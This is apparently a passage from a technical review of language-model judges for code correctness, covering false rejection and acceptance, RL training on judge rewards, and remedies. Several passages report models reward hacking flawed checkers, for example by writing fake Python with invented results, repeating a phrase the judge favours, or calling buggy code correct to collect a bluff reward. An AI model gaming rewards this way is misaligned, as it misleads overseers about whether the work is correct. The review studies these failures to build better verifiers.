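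The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The derivation would predict roughly this result, because a wrong program that a test suite always accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so training favors neither. But training works against a correct program that the judge persistently rejects, because that program gets less reward than every program the judge accepts. Zhang limits the conclusions to small models and short runs, and a model might learn to exploit more errors in a longer or larger run.

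Wrong acceptance does much more damage when the model can easily produce whatever triggers it. Egashira and colleagues changed their arithmetic checker to reward any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", both models learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

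A model can learn to exploit a language-model judge's weaknesses during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94.26% of the outputs from a model trained on a language-model judge's rewards were "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve that phrase.

### Which error does more harm?

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, argues that false acceptance is more directly linked than false rejection to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing the task. Ray tested simple search programs on deliberately faulty checkers. In 94 of 100 trials with the mathematics checker, a search found a wrong answer that earned the reward within two attempts. Ray also warns that excessive strictness can increase false rejection. The experiments did not show this effect, since the stricter mathematics checker rejected none of the 40 correct answers when tried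 on existing cases.

Trębacz and colleagues also put catching mistakes first in training, although OpenAI's deployed reviewer favours precision. Training checks can use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often works from incomplete specifications, so OpenAI trains its reviewer separately.

They also warn that a model that optimises for its reward too well may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs", but they don't report having measured this.

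The derivation supports OpenAI's tolerance of false alarms only if they are unrelated to the code's form. A judge that rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 10% of buggy ones has a *J* of 0.85. A stricter judge that rejects 40% of correct programs and accepts 2% of buggy ones has a *J* of 0.58. Training with either judge pushes the model in the right direction, though the stricter one needs about one and a half times as much training. If the extra rejections fall on unconventional code, the stricter judge also causes the drift, and the likely result is the stylised output OpenAI warns about. The extra task information should reduce false rejections caused by invented requirements, but it wouldn't help a judge follow an unfamiliar algorithm.

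The view that false acceptance is worse than false rejection holds up well for correctness. A false acceptance can reward a wrong program more than a correct one, and the model can then learn to produce the wrong one. False rejections alone can't cause this. Their harm is limited to slower learning and less variety, except on tasks where only an unusual solution works.

Rad and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern, but the difference is small. Gupta and Joshi report that, at the same *J* of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Clean rewards gave 20.8, so the size of *J* mattered much more than the type of error.

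Rad and colleagues' formula suggests that the order can reverse. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so the advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one becomes *J* divided by that standard deviation. The table applies the formula to two extreme judges, both with a *J* of 0.3.

| Attempts that are buggy | Judge falsely rejects 70%, never falsely accepts | Judge falsely accepts 70%, never falsely rejects |
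|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 2.47 |

When most attempts are buggy, training works better with a judge whose only errors are false rejections, because false acceptances would reward many buggy programs. Once nearly every attempt is correct, false rejections cause most of the noise, so a judge whose only errors are false acceptances works better. The model in the code experiments solved only about a fifth of its tasks, so most of its attempts were buggy. Many current code models start with much higher accuracy, at least on simple tasks. This prediction concerns random errors, and the code results above don't test it for models with high accuracy.

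The two errors are also harder to separate when a judge has preferences about style. In Moon and colleagues' study, the comment "correct code" made Llama 3.1 70B accept more programs, working or buggy. Adding useless functions had the same effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the rule above, a model trained with the Llama judge would learn to add the comment. Such a judge scores plain working code below padded working code and also accepts some padded buggy code.

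### Software agents trained on a judge's scores

Many real issues in code repositories come without usable tests, so developers have trained models to read and score the work of software agents, which are models that edit a whole repository. *Dockerless* (2026) lists several that score a proposed change without opening the repository. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) says that methods that don't run the code are sometimes sensitive to style instead of function, which would cause the drift.

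In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used such scores to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent. Their scoring model reads everything the agent did and returns a number from 0 to 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository issues, the agent solved 51.8% after training with tests alone and 54.8% after training with both tests and scores. With scores alone, the agent improved faster at first but ended up performing worse.

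An early version of the scoring model was about as good as the later one at picking the best of several attempts, but it often gave low scores to successful work and high scores to failures, and training with it collapsed. On another benchmark, Terminal Bench, the agent trained with a poorly calibrated scorer solved 15.0% of the tasks, compared with 31.3% for the agent trained with a better-calibrated one.

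The combined reward is 1 plus the judge's score for a change that passes the tests, and the judge's score alone for a finished change that fails. If the average scores match the acceptance rates in the invented example, correct conventional changes earn 1.95 on average, correct unconventional ones 1.60, and buggy ones that fail the tests 0.10. The tests ensure that working code earns more than code with bugs they catch. But conventional working code still earns 0.35 more than unconventional working code, so adding tests doesn't remove the drift toward conventional code.

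The same applies to *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which an agent refines the test-based reward by comparing its own attempts. The method limits the refinement so that a passing attempt always gets a higher reward than a failing one, but the agent's preferences still determine which passing attempts are rewarded more. If the agent favours solutions like those it usually writes, training could strengthen its habits.

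Tests can also be biased against unusual solutions, so replacing them with a judge might help. Shum and colleagues argue that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific, and that a judge's scores could reduce the bias towards particular solutions. No one has measured the size of the tests' bias or the judge's, so the replacement could make false rejections more or less common.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, trained an agent using only a judge's verdicts. The judge reads four proposed changes to the same issue together and picks out the correct ones. It classified 72.2% of individual changes correctly. After 300 training steps, the agent solved 26.2% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, 10 percentage points more than the model it started from, and its test results rose steadily along with its reward.

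That result fits the prediction that an imperfect judge can move training in the right direction. The evaluation set was roughly balanced between correct and incorrect changes, so 72.2% accuracy means a *J* of around 0.44. The result fits less well with another in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or lower left a model worse than it was before. The kind of errors a judge makes may explain the difference better than the number of errors.

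Comparing changes in groups could also affect unconventional code. Xu and colleagues designed the judge to use each change to help it assess the others. A correct change might seem wrong because it takes a different approach from the other three, but it could also reveal a flaw they share. The reported accuracy doesn't show which happens more often.

Both agent studies report how many issues the agents solved, but their results don't show whether the solutions became less varied or more conventional. There seems to be no published study that trains a code model on a judge's verdicts and measures this. For code, the drift away from working but unusual solutions is still a prediction.

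## What lowers false rejection without letting more bugs through?

The remedies that lowered false rejection most, with little or no increase in missed bugs, involved running code. Asking for reasons before the verdict also helps, but some judges then miss more bugs. Asking one model the same question several times does not help. The table compares trials by Jin and Chen, Mahmud, Moon and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues. A remedy that only makes a judge more lenient barely changes its *d′*, a measure of how well it tells correct programs from buggy ones.

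| Remedy | Judge and programs | Correct rejected | Buggy accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the judge's repair against the original | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| Reasons before verdict | Gemma 4 31B, Verilog | 38.6% → 15.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 2.1 → 2.8 |
| Reasons before verdict | GPT-4.1 mini, Verilog | 53.5% → 18.4% | 2.6% → 14.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
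| Majority of five answers | GPT-5.4, Verilog | 28.9% → 29.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 2.4 → 2.3 |
| Write tests, then judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 20.3% → 36.2% | 36.5% → 30.3% | 1.2 → 0.9 |
| Run code, after special training | Qwen3.6-35B, hard contest problems | 75.4% → about 23% | about 15% → about 11% | 0.3 → 2.0 |

Only Moon and colleagues tried their remedy on programs altered to look odd. For the others, the effect on the rejection gap is unknown.

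### Running the judge's own repair

Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks the judge to supply a repaired program if it answers "no". Their filter runs the original and the repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. It acts only on rejections that come with a repair.

| Original | Repair | What the filter infers | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The repair was unnecessary | Correct |
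| Passes | Fails | The repair broke a working program | Correct |
| Fails | Passes | The judge found a real bug | Wrong |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the repair may be at fault | Try again |

When both programs fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests, shows the judge the ones that failed, and lets it reconsider up to twice. If that doesn't resolve the question, the rejection stands.

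Suppose a judge rejects the bitwise majority function from the first section and offers the counting version as a repair. Both return 3 for [3, 3, 4] and 4 for [3, 4, 4], so the filter changes the verdict to "correct". If the judge instead rejects the sorting version that reads one index too low, and repairs it by raising the index, the two programs return different outputs for [3, 4, 4] and the rejection stands. The tests compare only outputs, so they don't penalize an unusual algorithm.

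Averaged over the five judges, the filter cut false rejection by more than half on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Correct rejected, before | After | Buggy accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

With the filter, GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 116 to 38, while its accepted bugs rose from zero to three. Jin and Chen attribute the extra accepted bugs to thin tests, which a buggy program can pass. The increase was largest on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. Gemini's rate of accepted bugs on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. The filter can't have caused this drop, because it never turns an acceptance into a rejection, so changes of about one percentage point may be run-to-run variation.

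The filter's main weakness is that it needs tests, and people use a judge because they don't have any. Anyone who had the benchmark's tests could run them on the original program and skip the judge. The correct programs here are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which should pass those tests, so the false rejections that remain after filtering must come mostly from GPT-4o's extra tests or from replies without a usable repair.

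The majority task shows how an extra test can wrongly confirm a rejection. If GPT-4o adds a test that expects None for [1, 2, 4], the counting version passes and the bitwise version fails. The filter then accepts the judge's claim of a bug, although the specification excludes that list. Jin and Chen told GPT-4o to keep to the specification and its examples, but when models were asked to write whole test suites for HumanEval, those suites failed most correct solutions, as the second section described.

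One part of the filter doesn't need known correct outputs. If the original and the repair give the same output on many varied inputs, the judge's verdicts conflict, because it rejected the original and accepted the repair. This check requires only inputs and a safe place to run code. When the outputs differ, the comparison can't show which program is wrong, so someone still has to work out the correct output for that input.

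### Reasons before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. The alternative, Reason-First, asked for the reason first and told the judge to trace the circuit's signals step by step. Mahmud also tested each change alone on the three judges that gained most, to find out which one mattered. Each cell gives the share of correct modules rejected, then the share of buggy ones accepted.

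| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 58.8%, 1.8% | 53.5%, 2.6% | 38.6%, 3.5% |
| Verdict first, then trace | 61.4%, 3.5% | 58.8%, 3.5% | 34.2%, 1.8% |
| Short reason first | 33.3%, 10.5% | 23.7%, 13.2% | 27.2%, 2.6% |
| Trace first | 19.3%, 8.8% | 18.4%, 14.0% | 15.8%, 3.5% |

Tracing after the verdict made answers about three times as long and lowered accuracy by about a point on average. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, with no instruction to trace, raised accuracy by 8 points. Moving the reason and also instructing the judge to trace raised it by 13 in total.

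Under the standard prompt, 15 responses gave a verdict and then an explanation that contradicted it. Gemma 4, for instance, accepted a module that should have computed XNOR, then wrote that the module computed XOR and was buggy. When the reason came first, all 15 verdicts were correct. Giving the verdict first may also be why asking for explanations didn't make Jin and Chen's judges more accurate.

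The three judges improved in different ways. Gemma rejected 26 fewer correct modules and missed no additional bugs. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 40 fewer correct modules but missed 13 more bugs, and its *d′* hardly moved, so most of its improvement came from greater leniency. GPT-4.1 fell in between, with 45 fewer false rejections and 8 more missed bugs. Llama 3.3 70B also became more lenient without getting better at telling correct code from buggy code. It rejected 28.9% of correct modules instead of 41.2%, and accepted 36.0% of buggy ones instead of 26.3%.

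A more lenient prompt can still be worth using even if it misses more bugs. If one program in ten were buggy, GPT-4.1 mini's new prompt would prevent about 316 false alarms per 1,000 programs and let through about 11 more bugs. That is an improvement unless missing a bug is more than about 28 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Tracing the code first made little difference for judges that already reasoned at length. Gemini 3.1 Pro made slightly fewer errors of both kinds, and gpt-oss-120b rejected three more correct modules. Tracing might help more with unconventional code, since a judge that has written out what a program does may rely less on comparing it with the usual solution. This is a guess, because most of Mahmud's correct modules were ordinary reference solutions.

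### Asking the same model again

If a judge's mistakes were random, a majority vote over several of its answers would remove most of them. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 16% of the Verilog modules. Five independent votes with that error rate would produce a wrong majority about 3% of the time.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers didn't help GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mahmud drew five answers per module from GPT-5.4, with some randomness in the sampling, and the majority was wrong on 16.7% of modules. All five answers were right on 184 of the 228 modules and all five were wrong on 28, so the vote was split on only 16. A judge that misunderstands a language rule will misapply it every time, and the same presumably holds for a judge that can't follow an unusual algorithm.

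Different models make different mistakes, so combining them can work a little better. The best trio (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b) rejected three correct modules and missed one bug, but Mahmud picked it after seeing the results. When he chose the models by cross-validation, which tests a choice on data not used to make it, the vote only matched the best single model, at 97.4%.

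Simulating only the modules on which two judges disagree looks more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules, and their verdict matched the label on 217. They both missed one bug, and they both rejected one module labelled correct, which must be the mislabelled module that all twelve judges rejected. So they never both rejected a module that was actually correct, and an engineer would have had to simulate only the nine modules on which they disagreed.

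Judges also did better when they saw the correct and buggy modules side by side and picked one, although Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of 114 pairs when the order changed. A reviewer who has only one program can't use this method.

### Writing tests without running them

Moon and colleagues prompted one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases for Python contest programs and then assess each program against them. The judge worked out what each test would return by reading the code, apparently without running anything.

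With the new prompt, the judge accepted 63.8% of unaltered correct programs, down from 79.7%, while its rejection of buggy ones rose only from 63.5% to 69.7%. It became worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because each test gives it another chance to expect the wrong output or misread the code.

The new prompt did weaken the effect of some superficial changes. Comments that misdescribed the program lowered acceptance of correct code by 10.8 points under the original prompt but by only 3.3 under the new one. The effect of random variable names on correct code didn't shrink, and if anything grew slightly.

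The test-writing prompt narrowed the rejection gap, but the judge accepted fewer of the correct misdescribed programs, 60.5% compared with 68.8% under the original prompt. The gap narrowed because the judge also became harsher towards ordinary correct programs. Evaluating a remedy for the gap therefore requires checking the false rejection rates of both groups.

### Rejecting only with a failing input

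Deng and colleagues' trained judge, Arbiter, can run code in a sandbox but can't see the official tests or a reference solution. Like the judges that only read the code, it must support a rejection with a program that generates a failing input, and it also writes a diagnosis. A separate system then checks that the input is legal under the problem's rules and that the candidate fails on it.

Checking whether the judge's input is legal directly addresses invented requirements. A judge that rejects the bitwise majority function for its answer to [1, 2, 4] would have to submit that list, and the check would discard it because it has no majority element.

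Access to tools by itself helped on easier contest problems but barely on harder ones. Deng and colleagues started with Qwen3.6-35B, which got 66.4% of verdicts right on the easier problems and 64.6% on the harder ones by reading alone. With tools, it got 85.6% and 65.3%. After training, it got 94.2% and 84.5%.

The training reward had to make the judge look for evidence. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts could do well by rejecting almost everything. In a trial with that reward, the judge's tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed below 58%. The final reward gives only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program, another 0.15 for producing a legal input, 0.75 if that input breaks the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Correctly accepting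 a program earns the full 1.00.

Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty for accepting faulty programs. The published precision and recall for the hard problems, which include 210 correct and 420 faulty programs, convert into counts:

| Penalty for accepting a faulty program | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 210 | 46 of 420 |
| 0.5 | 78 of 210 | 31 of 420 |

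The penalty prevented 15 wrong acceptances but caused 29 more wrong rejections. It mostly raised the threshold for accepting code, and Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version.

The same data give a rough idea of what would happen if nobody acted on a rejection without a working counterexample. A correct program has no legal input that breaks it, so false rejections would almost disappear. A judge would then miss every bug for which it couldn't find such an input. These figures are for the harder problems:

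| Judge | Rule | Correct rejected | Buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | Trust the verdict | 32.4% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | Require a working counterexample | about 0% | about 12% |
| Arbiter | Trust the verdict | about 23% | about 11% |
| Arbiter | Require a working counterexample | about 0% | about 21% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the rule would remove a third of all verdicts on correct code and increase missed bugs by about two points. Strong judges evidently find most bugs specifically enough to demonstrate them, while many of their false rejections rest on claims they can't demonstrate.

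To check the counterexamples, Deng and colleagues hired competitive programmers to write a reference solution and a program that recognises legal inputs. Someone without a reference solution would have to work out the right answer for one input, which is usually easier than assessing an argument about the whole program. A working counterexample is also evidence that the explanation given with it is correct. Three competitive programmers read 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses, and the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

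Unlike the Verilog judges, Arbiter did better when it judged each program several times. Choosing among 64 candidate programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, it picked a correct one 82.6% of the time with one call per candidate and 84.6% with eight. The highest possible score was 86.3%, because some problems had no correct candidate. A judge that runs code can try different inputs each time, so repeated calls may add information that rereading the code wouldn't.

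### How much should a counterexample pay?

Deng and colleagues had the official tests, so they could reward a verdict of "accepted" only when it was right. If the tests miss a bug, a reward based on them also rewards a judge for calling the buggy program correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what a model learns from such a reward. They gave a fixed reward *b* whenever the model called a program correct, without checking whether it was, and a larger reward *r* for a counterexample that worked. A failed counterexample earned nothing.

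If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, then on a buggy program an attempt is worth *pr* on average and a bluff is worth *b*. To a first approximation, the model should keep reporting bugs if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, using MBPP functions, half of which contained one inserted bug. The coder's *p* was 0.735 before this training, so with *b* set to 1, a ratio of 2 means a reward of about 2.7 for a working counterexample. At a ratio of 0.95, both models came to call nearly all the buggy programs correct.

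A high reward ratio made the two models reject more correct programs. At a ratio of 2, they accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about as many as before training (80% and 74%). At a ratio of 3, they accepted only 45% and 52%, though they caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs.

This reward never favors rejecting a correct program, since no counterexample to it can work. The extra rejections arise because the same parameters handle every program, so an update that makes "buggy" more likely for a buggy program also makes it more likely for a correct one. Updates on correct programs have the opposite effect. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the spillover from buggy to correct programs in the models before training and predicted that it would outweigh the opposing updates above a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the results at 2 and 3.

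In one run, the coder trained only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. It caught 92% of bugs after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. By step 30, it called none of the correct programs correct.

These results come mostly from single runs on small models, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other judges. Each inserted bug was a single small change to an ordinary solution. If unconventional programs resemble buggy ones more closely than ordinary programs do, the spillover might affect them more. Nobody seems to have tested this.

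### Training models to leave correct code alone

In a related study of code repair, *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct and counted how often the models returned them unchanged. Editing a correct program resembles rejecting it, because the edit usually comes with a claim that the program has a bug. The two aren't quite the same, though, since a request to fix a program already implies that something is wrong.

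They trained three Qwen models on 5,274 programs, each with a single-line bug. One version of the training rewarded a repair only for passing the unit tests. PreciseCoder also rewarded edits that were necessary. To measure this, the researchers found the smallest part of each edit that still fixed the bug, and worked out what share of the changed lines it made up. They combined this share, the precision, with the share of bugs repaired into a single score, *F*₁, and computed

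$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{tests passed} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times F_1$$

Suppose a one-line fix would do but the model changes four lines. If the tests pass, the precision is 1/4 and *F*₁ is 0.4, so the reward is 0.8 instead of 1. (In training they rescaled the two parts separately before adding them.)

| Model | Training | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken | Buggy programs repaired |
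|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | None | 30.6% | 19.3% | 36.5% |
| | Unit tests only | 19.3% | 17.8% | 55.1% |
| | PreciseCoder | 48.0% | 13.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 36.6% | 18.7% | 41.2% |
| | Unit tests only | 30.7% | 11.4% | 63.9% |
| | PreciseCoder | 51.6% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 31.1% | 15.5% | 72.9% |
| | Unit tests only | 26.9% | 12.6% | 76.3% |
| | PreciseCoder | 45.8% | 11.1% | 79.3% |

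Training on unit tests alone made all three models alter correct code more often, but they broke it slightly less often, so most of the extra edits did no harm. PreciseCoder left far more correct programs alone and repaired about as many buggy ones. Penalizing the number of changed lines also led models to leave more correct code alone, but at 4B and 9B those models repaired fewer bugs than models trained on unit tests alone.

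In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, a model trained only on buggy programs no longer judged any program correct. PreciseCoder also trained models only on buggy programs, but it rewarded them for changing no more than the bug required, and this habit carried over to programs with no bug. The trained models still altered about half of the correct programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without this training, did about as well as the trained 4B model.

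The reward might especially help with unconventional code, because a model that replaces a strange but nearly correct program with the usual solution changes many lines unnecessarily and loses part of the reward. Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether their models wrongly reject unusual programs less often.

### Correcting the score instead of the judge

Sometimes a judge's verdicts on individual programs matter less than their average, for example when a researcher uses a judge to estimate how often a code model is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for this case. It requires a calibration set, a sample of items with both a judge's verdict and a trusted label, from which the researcher estimates two rates:

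- *q*₁, the share of correct programs that the judge accepts
- *q*₀, the share of buggy programs that the judge rejects

If a code model's true accuracy is *θ*, the share of its programs that the judge accepts is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the corrected accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the calibration set gives *q*₁ = 0.95 and *q*₀ = 0.90. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the judge correctly accepts 76% of its programs and mistakenly accepts another 2%, so *p* is 0.78. The formula then gives 0.68/0.85, or 80%. It works equally well for a model that is right only 40% of the time, because it doesn't assume that correct programs are as common in the test data as in the calibration data.

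It does assume that the judge makes each error at the same rate in both. Suppose a second model is also 80% accurate but writes in an unconventional style, and the judge accepts only 60% of its correct programs. Now *p* is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.50 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.85} \approx 47\%$$

The two models are equally good, but their reported scores differ by 33 points. The statistical correction makes the second model's result slightly worse than the raw acceptance rate of 50%, while making it look more authoritative.

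When a judge's errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the data by that feature, estimating both rates within each group, correcting each group's result and averaging the corrected results. Here the feature would be style. With the right acceptance rate for unconventional code, 0.60, the formula gives 0.40/0.50, or 80% again.

This correction requires a researcher to know which programs count as unconventional and to have enough correct ones with trusted labels. With 50 such programs, an estimate of a 60% acceptance rate would typically be off by about 7 points, which would move the corrected accuracy to 70% or 93%, depending on the direction of the error.
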